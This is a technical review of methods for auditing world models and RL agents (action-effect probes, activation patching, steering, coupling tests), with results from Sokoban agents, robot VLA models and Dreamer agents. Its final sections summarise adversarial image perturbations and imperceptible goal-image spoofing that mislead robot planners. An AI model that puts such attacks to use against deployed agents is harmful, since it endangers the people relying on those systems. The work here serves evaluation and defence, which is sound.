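| Propagation | Has the model imagine the same actions and applies the probe to the imagined endpoints | The model mispredicts the effect |

The auditor starts the warehouse robot 8 metres from the pallet in two runs. In one, the robot drives on for ten steps and ends 3 metres from the pallet. In the other, it turns off and ends 12 metres away, so the choice of action changes the final distance by 9 metres. The probe estimates these distances as 3.5 and 11.5 metres when given the encoded real endpoints, a difference of 8 metres, so it can detect the effect. When given the model's imagined endpoints, it estimates 11 and 12 metres, a difference of 1 metre.

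The auditor then compares these results with three references. The first and simplest predicts no effect, which is wrong by 9 metres here. The model's predicted effect of 1 metre is wrong by 8, so the model is only slightly better. The second, persistence, predicts that the pallet will stay 8 metres away whatever the robot does. It misses the two endpoints by 5 and 4 metres, an average of 4.5, while the model misses them by 8 and 0, an average of 4. The third applies the probe to the real endpoints, which shows how well the probe could do with a perfect prediction. The resulting effect is wrong by only 1 metre, so most of the model's error does not come from the probe.

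If the pallet had been in a side aisle, the distances from it to the ends of the two routes might have differed by only 5 centimetres. A probe with an error of half a metre could not detect that difference, so the audit would stop at the real-effect check. Vakalis calls such a model uncertified because nobody has shown whether its predictions are right or wrong.

Vakalis applied the audit to three groups of models, each tested on 96 separate families of situations. On Cheetah, the query was the runner's torso speed after five steps. On Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object, the query was the hinge's rotation speed. PreJEPA is a set of five transition models that all use the same image encoder, which other researchers had already trained.

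| Task and model | Capture $R^2$ | Real-effect $R^2$ | Predicted-effect $R^2$ | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 | 3 of 3 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 | 0 of 5 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 | 1 of 3 |

A failure is severe if the predicted-effect score and its whole 95% interval are below zero. All three LeWorldModel runs on Cheetah failed severely, and their predictions were worse than assuming that the actions had no effect. The real-effect scores for these runs were also low, so the probe detected only a modest part of what the actions did. But a weak probe alone can't explain why it did much better on the real endpoints than on the imagined ones.

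The models did respond to the actions. The change they predicted in the whole internal state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. But the part of the predicted change that the probe reads as speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times as large. An auditor who compared only whole internal states would have seen little wrong. If predicted effects are unrelated to the real ones and $g$ times as large, the expected $R^2$, measured against a prediction of no effect, is $1-(1+g^2) = -g^2$. For these values of $g$, that gives −2.9 to −6.8, a range that includes the scores in the table.

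PreJEPA failed differently, predicting effects close to zero, so it did about as well as assuming no effect. All five models were still reliably worse than the real-endpoint reference, as were all three LeWorldModel runs on Finger Spin. Those three runs differed only in random seed, but one failed severely while the other two predicted part of the effect. A result from one trained model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one with the same design.

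On Cheetah, LeWorldModel does well on operator error but badly on the audit. Operator error measures how well the model predicts where the runner ends up across a range of quantities, which depends largely on the runner's starting state and on motion common to all the actions. The audit measures only how well the model predicts the difference an action makes to one quantity. Min and colleagues' formula shows that a model can predict the shared part well and still get the differences wrong. Vakalis's more general explanation is that the coarse score mixes several sources of error and does not match the actions.

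Vakalis also audited three separately trained TD-MPC2 runs, but every main comparison stopped at the capture or real-effect check, so TD-MPC2 did not pass where LeWorldModel had failed. The evidence on action effects therefore comes from eleven trained models on two tasks, with one query per task and a horizon of five steps. Vakalis did not test whether choosing models by their audit results would improve their reward.

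### Recovering the action from its effect

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, approach the problem from the opposite direction. If actions have distinct effects, one should be able to work out the action from the states before and after it. They train one probe to do this on real transitions, where the encoder supplies both states, and another on predicted transitions, where the model supplies the second state. Testing each probe on both kinds gives four errors, which they call the Action-Consistency Transfer Matrix:

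| | Tested on real transitions | Tested on predicted transitions |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe trained on real transitions** | Whether actions leave distinct traces in the encoded observations | Whether predicted effects resemble real ones |
| **Probe trained on predicted transitions** | Whether the model's traces of actions also occur in reality | Whether the predictions differ between actions at all |

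The cross-tests matter because the transition model receives the action as an input. The robot's model could record "turned left" in some unused part of the predicted state while leaving the pallet where it was. A probe would then identify the action perfectly from predicted transitions but fail on real ones.

Chen and colleagues produced this fault deliberately. They trained LeWorldModel-style models with an extra loss that made actions easy to recover, either from real transitions or from predicted ones. On OGBench-Cube, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube, applying the loss to real transitions raised planning success from 74% to 84%. Applying it to predicted transitions cut the error in recovering actions from them by about two thirds, but raised success only to 78%. On the simpler TwoRoom task, applying it to predicted transitions worked slightly better, with 94% success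 against 92%, so the fault doesn't always hurt planning.

They also compared the errors with planning success across a pool of models for the cube task. Ordinary prediction loss had a rank correlation of 0.50 with success, with both oriented so that higher meant better. The error in recovering actions from real transitions had a correlation of 0.81, and adding a term for the cross-test on predicted transitions raised it only to 0.82. The error on real transitions is a property of the encoder, since computing it doesn't involve the transition model, so an auditor can use it to compare models but not to check whether a model's predictions are right.

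The combined score ordered 82.8% of 1,865 pairs of models correctly, and 98.8% of the 841 pairs whose success rates differed by more than five percentage points. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each model appears in many pairs and Chen and colleagues set the weight of the cross-test term using the same pool. With that weight, the score ordered only 68.5% of pairs correctly when comparing LeWorldModel-style models with models from another family, DINO-WM. Refitting the weight on both families raised this to 89.9%, but the refitted score ordered only 32.5% of 40 pairs within the DINO-WM family correctly, which is worse than guessing.

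### Counterfactual auditing in robotics

A faithful model would be a useful auditing tool. An engineer could use it to predict what would have happened if the robot had turned earlier, without sending a robot into the aisle. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, call this counterfactual auditing and point out that it depends on the model correctly predicting the effects of alternative actions.

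Their test makes a small change to one action and leaves the later actions as they were. Let $\Delta$ be the resulting change in the real outcome and $\hat\Delta$ the change in the predicted one. The Action Perturbation score is

$$
\mathrm{AP} = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta\rVert}{\lVert \Delta\rVert},
$$

averaged so that cases with a larger real effect count for more. If a nudge to the steering moves the robot 10 centimetres further from the pallet and the model predicts 4, the score is 0.6. A model that ignores the nudge scores 1, and one that predicts 25 centimetres scores 1.5. An error that is the same with and without the nudge cancels out.

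Gaggar and colleagues took a published TD-MPC2 model and retrained only its transition model, each time on 100,000 steps of a different kind of data. They tested the three versions on two simulated tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg. Each task had 50 recorded runs, from which they generated 34,400 perturbed trials by resetting the simulator. Lower scores are better, and the last row gives the score when the probe reads the real endpoints:

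| Training data | Push, 5 steps | Push, 10 steps | Peg, 5 steps | Peg, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.39 | 2.23 |
| Demonstrations with noise added to the actions | 0.62 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 1.43 |
| Even coverage of the workspace | 2.28 | 3.65 | 1.53 | 1.98 |
| Real endpoints | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

On the peg task, the models trained on demonstrations with and without noise had the same one-step state prediction error, 0.025, but their one-step Action Perturbation scores were 0.65 with noise and 0.89 without. The scores presumably differed because the demonstrations alone contained few departures from the expert's actions.

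On the cube task, however, noise gave worse scores after both one step and ten. At ten steps, five of the six scores were above 1 and the other was 0.97, so the models' predictions about alternative actions were at best about as good as assuming that the change made no difference. Ten steps in these tasks may cover a very different distance from ten in the pallet query, but the result is a reason to test the full horizon rather than extrapolate from a shorter one.

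This is a workshop paper with one base model and two tasks. The method also needs exact resets, which limits it to simulation for now. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a world model for robots, lists a similar test as future work. The test would run several actions from matched starting states, on a real robot or a simulator, and compare the results with the predictions. In *DreamTrue* (2026), three people looked for defects in 960 generated videos of robots carrying out alternative actions. People can spot a cube that passes through a gripper, but a video without visible defects may still show the wrong outcome.

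### How accurate the predictions need to be

An agent can choose good actions even when its world model is unfaithful. *VPFlow* (2026) reports an agent that navigated a simulated maze despite large errors in its predicted internal states, because it still estimated the values of those states accurately. The paper concludes that value errors indicate how well an agent plans better than errors in the internal state do. That is reasonable for an agent with a single purpose, but, as with MuZero, accurate values don't guarantee a correct answer to an audit query about something that doesn't affect reward.

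A model that predicts effects well on average may still choose actions poorly. *Action Representation for Spatial Generalization in Robot World Models* (2026) compared three ways of describing a robot's actions to its world model in 72 simulated scenes with irregular fruit. Describing actions relative to the fruit's body instead of the room raised the rank correlation between predicted and real action quality from about zero to 0.43, but the share of cases in which the model picked the best action fell from 5.0% to 0.6%. Describing actions relative to the fruit's surface raised the correlation to 0.53 and the share of best choices to 37.8%. An auditor who cares about which action the model selects should therefore check how often it ranks the best action first, as well as how accurate the whole ranking is.

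Min and colleagues tested how much prediction error contributes to errors in ranking actions. They ranked the same actions twice, first by the distance from the goal to each predicted outcome and then by the distance from the goal to each encoded real outcome, and compared both rankings with the physical results. For LeWorldModel on Reacher, using the real outcomes raised the rank correlation from 0.464 to 0.975, so nearly all the loss came from prediction. On PushT, in which the agent pushes a block into place, the correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.631, which leaves a substantial loss that better prediction wouldn't remove. On the cube task, both correlations were near zero. Even a perfect transition model would not have helped, because distance in the internal state was almost unrelated to how close the cube was to its goal.

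## Testing whether the agent acts on what its state represents

A robot can correctly represent the pallet and predict where each route leads, yet choose its route based on something else, such as a report from the fleet server. A successful probe doesn't rule this out.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, can represent the instruction without acting on it. In all five models they tested, a linear probe identified the category of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet one model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 96% of tasks in one simulated set with no instruction. Another, π0.5, did a task it was told not to do in 29 of 30 trials. The instruction mattered more when the scene left the goal open. On such tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 98% with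 the correct instruction to 12% without one. An agent may therefore use a quantity in some situations and ignore it in others, so the auditor has to test the situations that the audit query covers.

The test is to change the agent's internal representation of a quantity, keep its observations the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers did this with Othello-GPT by flipping a disc in its internal representation of the board.

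### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of the internal state in one run with the corresponding part from another. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) lists causal tracing, causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention as other names for it. The two runs should differ only in the quantity under test. For the warehouse robot, the procedure is:

1. Put the pallet at the entrance to aisle 3, drive the robot past it and behind the rack to the junction, and save the images and the state at every step.
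2. Repeat the drive from the same floor marks with the same actions, but with the pallet in aisle 5, which is on neither route.
3. Replay the first run in software, overwrite the state at the junction with the state from the second run, and let the planner continue with the same random draws.
4. Compare the estimated times and the chosen route with those of both original runs.

The auditor should first replace the whole state. Since the planner's rollouts start from that state, this should reproduce the second run's choice. If it doesn't, the planner has another source of information or the code contains a mistake. The auditor can then replace only $h$, only $z$, or smaller groups of entries.

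Suppose the robot estimates 104 seconds through aisle 3 in the first run and 48 in the second. If replacing half the entries of $h$ lowers the estimate to 62, the patch produces $(104-62)/(104-48)$, or 75%, of the full effect.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying correct information into a faulty run tests whether that information is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying faulty information into a correct run tests whether the original information was necessary. The two directions can give different results. If the state holds two copies of the pallet's position and the planner needs only one, corrupting one copy changes nothing, but restoring one copy after both are lost repairs the route.

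The same guide recommends using at least one continuous measure. Patching the represented chance of a blocked aisle from 0.8 to 0.45 lowers the estimated time through the aisle from 104 seconds to 76. The detour takes 70 seconds, so the robot still chooses it, and an auditor who recorded only the route would miss the patch's effect.

### Steering along a direction and removing it

Patching needs a second run that differs in the right way. With a linear probe, the auditor can instead edit the state directly. If $w$ is the vector of the probe's weights, the smallest change to the state $s$ that raises the probe's reading by $\Delta$ metres is

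$$
s' = s + \frac{\Delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w .
$$

This is steering. If $w$ has length 2, moving the represented pallet 6 metres further away requires a change of length 3.

To remove the direction, the auditor gives every state the same reading, normally the one for the average state $\bar s$:

$$
s' = s - \frac{w\cdot(s-\bar s)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w .
$$

Setting the component along $w$ to zero instead could be misleading, because zero may stand for a particular distance, such as a pallet touching the bumper. After editing the states, the auditor should train new probes on them. If the new probes still recover the distance, the state also holds it in some other form.

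Redundant storage is a common reason for removal to have no effect. When Grant and colleagues switched off single learned features in vision-language-action models, nothing changed in 28–92% of the combinations of concept and task, which fits with the models storing concepts redundantly. A change in behaviour after removal is therefore more informative than no change, although the agent may have failed because the removal damaged it more generally. *How to use and interpret activation patching* advises patching instead of removal in most situations.

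### Controls for an internal edit

An edit may change behaviour just because it disturbs the network, so the auditor should repeat it with random directions of the same length. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes a navigation model that wrote out its reasoning on 12% of occasions without steering. Steering along a direction meant to encourage reasoning raised this to 20%, 55%, 90% and 100% as the strength increased. Random directions at the same strengths lowered it to between 1.6% and 3.0%, so disturbance alone couldn't explain the increase.

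The edited state should also stay within the range that the agent normally produces. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions, and gave tentative evidence that some of them push a model into abnormal behaviour. Staying in this range is harder with DreamerV3 because it samples $z$ from discrete distributions. Adding a fraction of a direction to the sampled $z$ gives the actor a kind of input it has never received. The auditor can avoid this by steering the logits and sampling a new $z$ from them.

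*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) compares a robot model's steered activations with those from ordinary successful and failed runs. Steering moved the activations towards those of successful runs. When a steered run failed, its activations had shifted only partly or had drifted back. The comparison used only the two directions that best separated success from failure, however, and an edited state could look normal in those two but abnormal in hundreds of others. The auditor should therefore also measure the edited state's distance from the nearest recorded states using the whole activation vector.

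Finally, the auditor checks for unintended effects by reading other quantities, such as the robot's own position, before and after the edit. If changing the pallet's represented position also changes the robot's, the auditor can't tell which change caused the robot to take a different route.

### Moving only the represented pallet

For the warehouse robot, the auditor writes down the expected route for each edit before making it. In the first four rows, the real pallet and the camera images are those of the run with the pallet at the entrance to aisle 3:

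| Edit to the state at the junction | Expected time through aisle 3 | Expected route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 seconds | Detour |
| Move the pallet to aisle 5 | About 48 seconds | Aisle 3 |
| Move the pallet two metres further into aisle 3 | Still about 104 seconds | Detour |
| Random change of the same size | Still about 104 seconds | Detour |
| In the run with the pallet in aisle 5, move it to the entrance to aisle 3 | About 104 seconds | Detour |

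The last row helps catch a mistake that random directions might miss. If the robot falls back on the shorter route whenever something disturbs its state, moving the pallet out of aisle 3 will appear to work, but moving it into aisle 3 will not. The third row tests whether the robot responds to the pallet blocking the aisle or to any change in the pallet's position.

If the probe's reading changes as intended but the estimated time doesn't, the planner may not use that part of the state, or it may rely on another copy of the same information. If the estimate changes but the route doesn't, something outside the rollouts may determine the route.

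### A Sokoban agent that plans without a separate world model

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used steering to test whether an agent had learned to plan without a built-in transition model. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

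The agent is a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An encoder reads the board and passes it to three recurrent layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square. The layers run three times before each move (each run is a "tick"), and their contents carry over to the next move. Training rewarded the agent for solving puzzles and included no objective for predicting the next board.

Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either answer can be "never". Both describe the future, so the researchers could label a square only after the agent had finished the puzzle. Their linear probes read only the 32 numbers for one square and did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped little, which suggests the network stores each part of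 the plan at the square it concerns.

Across the whole board, the answers form paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues observed these paths growing from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In one puzzle, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the way, and then switched to a longer route. These examples are hand-picked, so the interventions are stronger evidence.

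For the interventions, they designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, in which the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The controls used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length:

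| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent also had to finish the puzzle, so the edits did not succeed merely by breaking the agent. For the agent's path, results with random vectors varied greatly, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors, so a single random set could have made the intervention look much better or worse. Each column covers 200 puzzles, which the researchers made by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs.

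Extra computation also improved the agent's plans. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately over the 15 additional ticks. They also built puzzles in which an obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved at least half of these puzzles without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three extra steps to do so when it had length 14, as one would expect if its search had to work back from the far end. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plans well.

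### How the network stores and extends a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the mechanism in another agent of the same design. The agent's three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square. They found that 59 of these are "path channels". In a channel for "right", for example, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will later move right from there. Researchers can read the plan from these channels without a probe.

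They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, against 82.5% for steering along a probe direction. For the agent-movement channels, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. A direction that works well for reading a quantity can therefore work poorly for changing it, so a failed edit along a probe direction doesn't show that the agent ignores the quantity.

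The weights connecting the path channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, encode how each move changes a position. If a plan pushes a box right from one square, the kernels extend the path to the next square. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a path and spread back along it so that another route can take over. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The kernels form part of a transition model inside a network that nobody trained to have one. Four other training runs produced similar structures. Taufeeque and colleagues haven't explained the whole network, and they don't know, for example, what determines when it switches between boxes.

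Perception, memory and planning share this network's hidden state but use partly separate channels. Eight channels mainly mark targets, and some of these also mark boxes or the agent. The path channels hold the plan, and another eight channels select the next action. The encoder also writes directly into the path channels. It starts paths at boxes and targets and erases moves the agent has made, so an error in what the encoder detects can enter the plan.

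To test memory, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over from earlier and let the network recompute it from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them reduced it by 41.3%, but erasing the 37 non-path channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The network therefore mainly carries forward its plan. The agent can always see the whole board, so the network can immediately recover the objects' positions from the current image. A robot that has to remember a hidden pallet may divide its state differently.

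A shared hidden state also doesn't guarantee that the agent's plan follows what it sees. In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, the agent kept to its longer route after they opened a shorter route by removing a wall.

### Steering robots that follow instructions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered models that control robot arms. These models contain fixed vectors that each make certain words more likely. The researchers grouped vectors associated with words such as "slow" or "fast" and set the activation of each group to a fixed strength while the robot acted.

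The simulation experiment ran OpenVLA on ten tasks, with ten runs per task at each setting. The "fast" groups produced hand movements on average 27.73% larger than the "slow" groups did. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the reported effect sizes ranged from almost nothing to about 1.4 standard deviations.

They also trained π0-FAST on a real arm, using 75 demonstrations with different lifting heights for one task and 120 with different speeds for another. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. In ten trials per condition, steering towards "low" gave the lowest movements and steering towards "slow" gave the slowest. Steering towards "high" and "fast" made little difference, perhaps because the model already moved high and fast. Random vectors had little effect, and adding the word to the instruction had less effect than steering. In the speed test,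 however, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions while the researchers recorded the immediate commands the steered model would have given, so the test did not measure a complete steered run.

Grant and colleagues intervened more drastically. While a model attempted one task, they replaced its activations near the output, at every time step, with activations recorded during another task. In simulation, excluding cases too close to call, π0.5 followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time, but two other models did so only 52.1% and 57.0% of the time. On a physical arm running π0.5, the replacement produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. The arm did the recorded task in one of 48 trials when they used random directions of the same size instead, and in none of 49 when they replaced nothing.

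They then moved the recorded task's object by 10–15 centimetres. With the recorded activations patched in, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials, but without them it reached for the new one. Grant and colleagues conclude that these activations encode a movement to fixed coordinates instead of an instruction to pick up an object. The results fit that conclusion, though patches this close to the output can override anything the model computed earlier. An auditor who wants to know whether the warehouse robot uses its memory of the pallet should patch the shared state, since overwriting the actor's last layer would change the robot's behaviour whether or not it uses that memory.

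### When the policy or value network makes its own predictions

The Sokoban studies give some support to Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's suggestion that TD-MPC2's policy or value network compensates for its poor rollouts, because they show that a network trained only through reward can learn to predict the effects of its moves. They don't show that this happens in TD-MPC2, whose rollouts may still contain the task-specific differences its planner needs. The Sokoban agent had no separate transition model, and it had several rounds of recurrent computation to plan with. A value network can compensate more simply, since its output is already a prediction of future reward. If an agent plans a few steps ahead and uses its value network to estimate the reward after that, errors in a 30-step rollout may not affect its choice.

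The intervention that would decide between the explanations is to swap the rollouts while keeping the outputs of the policy and value networks fixed. Suppose the warehouse robot also had a policy that proposed routes and a value network that estimated the time remaining on each. The auditor records these outputs and the rollouts at the junction, once with aisle 3 blocked and once with it clear, and then combines them:

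| Rollouts from | Policy and value outputs from | Route if the rollouts decide | Route if the policy or value network decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clear run | The blocked run | Aisle 3 | Detour |
| The blocked run | The clear run | Detour | Aisle 3 |

Both routes must remain available in every test, or the policy could determine the choice by not proposing one of them. If the robot follows the rollouts, they contain what it needs despite their errors. If it follows the other outputs, the auditor can swap the policy's proposals and the value estimates separately to find out which one affects the choice. The swap doesn't apply to DreamerV3, whose actor uses no rollouts in live operation, so the auditor has to look for predictions inside the actor itself.

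The policy may also have learned a habit, such as taking the detour whenever it remembers a pallet, without predicting how long either route will take. To check this, the auditor can lengthen the detour from 70 seconds to 110. A robot that predicts aisle 3 will take 104 seconds should now enter the aisle, while one that follows the habit will still take the detour. The robot must have information about the longer detour, and the combination of a remembered pallet and a long detour should be rare in its training data, because otherwise it could have learned a separate habit for that case.

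## Testing whether one fault affects perception, memory and planning together

To find out whether a single fault damages several functions, the auditor has to introduce that fault deliberately and measure every function that might suffer. Editing the state shows only whether one choice depends on one quantity. Searching the robot's records for occasions when several functions failed at once would take less work, but functions can fail at the same time without being coupled.

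### Errors that occur together without a common fault

Suppose the auditor marks, for each of 1,000 recorded scenes, whether the robot remembered the pallet's position and whether it chose a safe route. In 200 hard scenes, with long occlusions and heavy traffic, memory and planning each fail 40% of the time. In the 800 easy scenes, each fails 2.5% of the time. Each is wrong in 80 + 20 = 100 scenes, an overall error rate of 10%. If the errors were independent, the auditor would expect both in 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 scenes.

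But if the errors are independent only within each group, the expected number is

$$200 \times 0.4^2 + 800 \times 0.025^2 = 32 + 0.5 = 32.5 .$$

Planning is then wrong in 32.5% of the scenes where memory is wrong and in 7.5% of the others. The difficulty of the scenes accounts for this entire difference, which could otherwise be mistaken for strong coupling between memory and planning.

Analysing the hard and easy scenes separately removes the excess here, but only because the two groups capture every difference in difficulty. Suppose 100 of the hard scenes have an error rate of 70% and the other 100 a rate of 10%. The average is still 40%, but the expected number of joint errors among the hard scenes rises from 32 to 50. An auditor who knew only that these scenes were hard would find 18 more joint errors than expected and might attribute them to the shared state. A controlled fault avoids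 this problem because the auditor runs the same scene with and without it, which keeps the difficulty constant.

### The coupling test

The test has four steps:

1. Introduce one controlled fault and leave everything else unchanged. For the warehouse robot, the auditor could replay recorded drives with the pallet blanked out of the camera images.
2. Measure each function separately, with and without the fault.
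3. Restore only the affected part of the state, by patching in the values from the fault-free run.
4. Measure each function again.

The auditor measures each function separately. For memory, the auditor uses a probe to read the pallet's position at the junction. For prediction, the auditor compares the imagined results of fixed action sequences with the real ones. For perception, the auditor gives the encoder a new image of a half-hidden pallet and checks whether the posterior, which also depends on $h$, represents the pallet. For planning, the auditor counts unsafe routes, meaning those that enter a blocked aisle.

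The invented results below include a control in which the auditor restores an unrelated part of the state of the same size:

| Error | No fault | Fault | Pallet position restored | Unrelated part restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: position wrong by more than half a metre | 4% | 60% | 4% | 60% |
| Prediction: distance after ten steps wrong by more than a metre | 8% | 56% | 16% | 55% |
| Perception: half-hidden pallet missed | 6% | 18% | 8% | 18% |
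| Planning: unsafe route | 5% | 45% | 13% | 44% |

The fault raises the share of unsafe routes by 40 percentage points, from 5% to 45%. Restoring only the pallet's position lowers it to 13%, so that part of the state accounts for 32 of the 40 points, or 80%. The remaining 8 points may come from other entries that the fault changed, from a second copy of the position, or from an incomplete patch. With 200 independent runs per condition, the 95% interval for the 80% estimate runs from about 66% to 94%.

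The evidence of coupling comes from the prediction, perception and planning rows. The memory result after restoration is not evidence, because the probe reads the same entries that the auditor has just replaced. Prediction and perception both improve, and neither uses the other's output in this test, so the faulty state was a common cause of their errors. The planner works from the predictions, so the error reached it through them.

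The rest of the state may account for more than the remaining 20%. Suppose the auditor restores everything except the pallet's position and unsafe routes fall to 25%, an improvement of 20 points. The two improvements then add up to 52 points, more than the increase in unsafe routes that the fault caused. This can happen if, in some scenes, correcting either part alone is enough to make the robot take the safe route.

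If the planner reads only the state, restoring the whole state from the fault-free run would bring unsafe routes back to 5%, because the planner would repeat its fault-free calculation. This would happen whether the fault had damaged the pallet's position, the robot's own position or every entry, so the result wouldn't show which entries were damaged. A full restoration is still useful for finding bypasses. If 20% of routes remained unsafe, the planner would have to be getting faulty information from outside the state.

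The strength of the fault matters too. A very strong fault can push the state so far from anything in training that every function fails, which is evidence of general damage but little evidence of what the functions share. A weak one may leave every function intact and make a coupled agent look robust. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a test can be too weak. A more thorough search for damaging image changes roughly doubled DreamerV3's measured loss of reward, from 0.497 to 1.034 on Atari games and from 0.319 to 0.682 on control tasks. The auditor should therefore run the test at several strengths and report the weakest fault that impairs each function.

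### Image faults in four Dreamer agents

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) come close to the second step of this test. They made small changes to the camera images of four Dreamer-family agents on 20 simulated tasks, ten robot manipulation tasks from MetaWorld and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Using full access to the agent's weights, they chose each change to disturb one internal quantity as much as possible. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

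The table gives the results for R2-Dreamer, a variant that doesn't reconstruct images and had the best average score of the four. A score of 1 would mean full performance at every strength of change.

| What the image change was meant to disturb | MetaWorld | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random noise) | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| The actor's choice of action | 0.587 | 0.351 |
| The actor's certainty | 0.468 | 0.381 |
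| The critic's estimate of future reward | 0.497 | 0.350 |
| The state, by moving $h$ and $z$ away from their normal values | 0.597 | 0.391 |
| The agreement between prior and posterior | 0.651 | 0.421 |

All five targeted changes did much more harm than noise did. The change aimed at the critic did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and the one aimed at the actor's certainty did the most in 28. The changes aimed at the state and at the agreement between prior and posterior each did the most damage in only four. The state still matters, because the other changes also had to pass through it to reach the actor.

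The main scores measure only how well the agent did its task. When a change aimed at the critic lowers the score, readers can't tell from the score how much the state, the prior or the actor's certainty also changed in that run. Zhang and colleagues also used a different image change for each quantity, so the table compares five faults rather than the effects of one fault on five functions.

They did apply one common measure to all five, on a single frame of a reaching task. They covered small patches of the image in turn and recorded how much the actor's output shifted, to find which regions it depended on. Averaged over the four agents, the target region's share of this sensitivity fell from about 3.4% to between 2.2% and 2.4%, whichever quantity the change was meant to disturb. This suggests that changes aimed at different functions also affect what the actor responds to, but one frame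 is very little evidence.

On the same reaching task, image changes calculated for one agent also harmed the other three. Those calculated for Dreamer-InfoNCE did the most harm, with losses of 0.76 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. The four agents have separate weights but learned the same tasks under the same training protocol. An auditor who uses a separately trained agent as the uncoupled control should therefore check that it doesn't independently fail on the same images.

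### A false goal in LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel plans towards an encoded picture of the goal, so an error in that encoding should mislead the planner even if every prediction is correct. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues tested this in *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) on Push-T, the block-pushing task. They altered the goal image too slightly for a person to notice, but the encoder tended to encode the block as about 17 pixels from its true goal position.

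| Goal image | Success over 300 episodes |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.0% |
| Altered by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels | 32.3% |
| Altered by at most 8 levels | 21.3% |
| Random noise of up to 8 levels | 87.7% |
| Clean picture of the false goal | 18.3% |
| Newly drawn picture of the true goal | 85.3% |

The controls make this a persuasive result. Noise did no harm, and neither did drawing the true goal again. A clean picture of the false goal did slightly more harm than the altered image, as one would expect if the planner was correctly pursuing the wrong goal. An independent probe, trained only on clean images, placed the block nearer the false position in 73% of scenes with the smaller alteration. With the larger one, the block ended nearer the false goal than the true one in 65% of episodes. Altering the live camera images instead of the goal cut success to 35.3%. (The surprise signal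 can't detect a false goal, because the model never predicts the goal image.)

A planner can still succeed when its state is false. On the cube task, the larger alteration closed 97% of the squared distance between the encoded goal and the false one, but the success rate fell only from 70.0% to 53.2%. In 73.2% of these episodes, the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start. In the others, the planner succeeded only 38.8% of the time even with the correct goal, which left less room for the success rate to fall. A coupling test on such a task would underestimate how strongly planning depends on the state.

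Bhosikar and colleagues also found that the test itself can cause a failure. When they redrew goal images for the Reacher arm without moving the arm, success fell from 56% to 27–30% because their software had shifted the pattern on the floor. The auditor should therefore include a sham fault, which puts the images through the same processing without changing the quantity under test.

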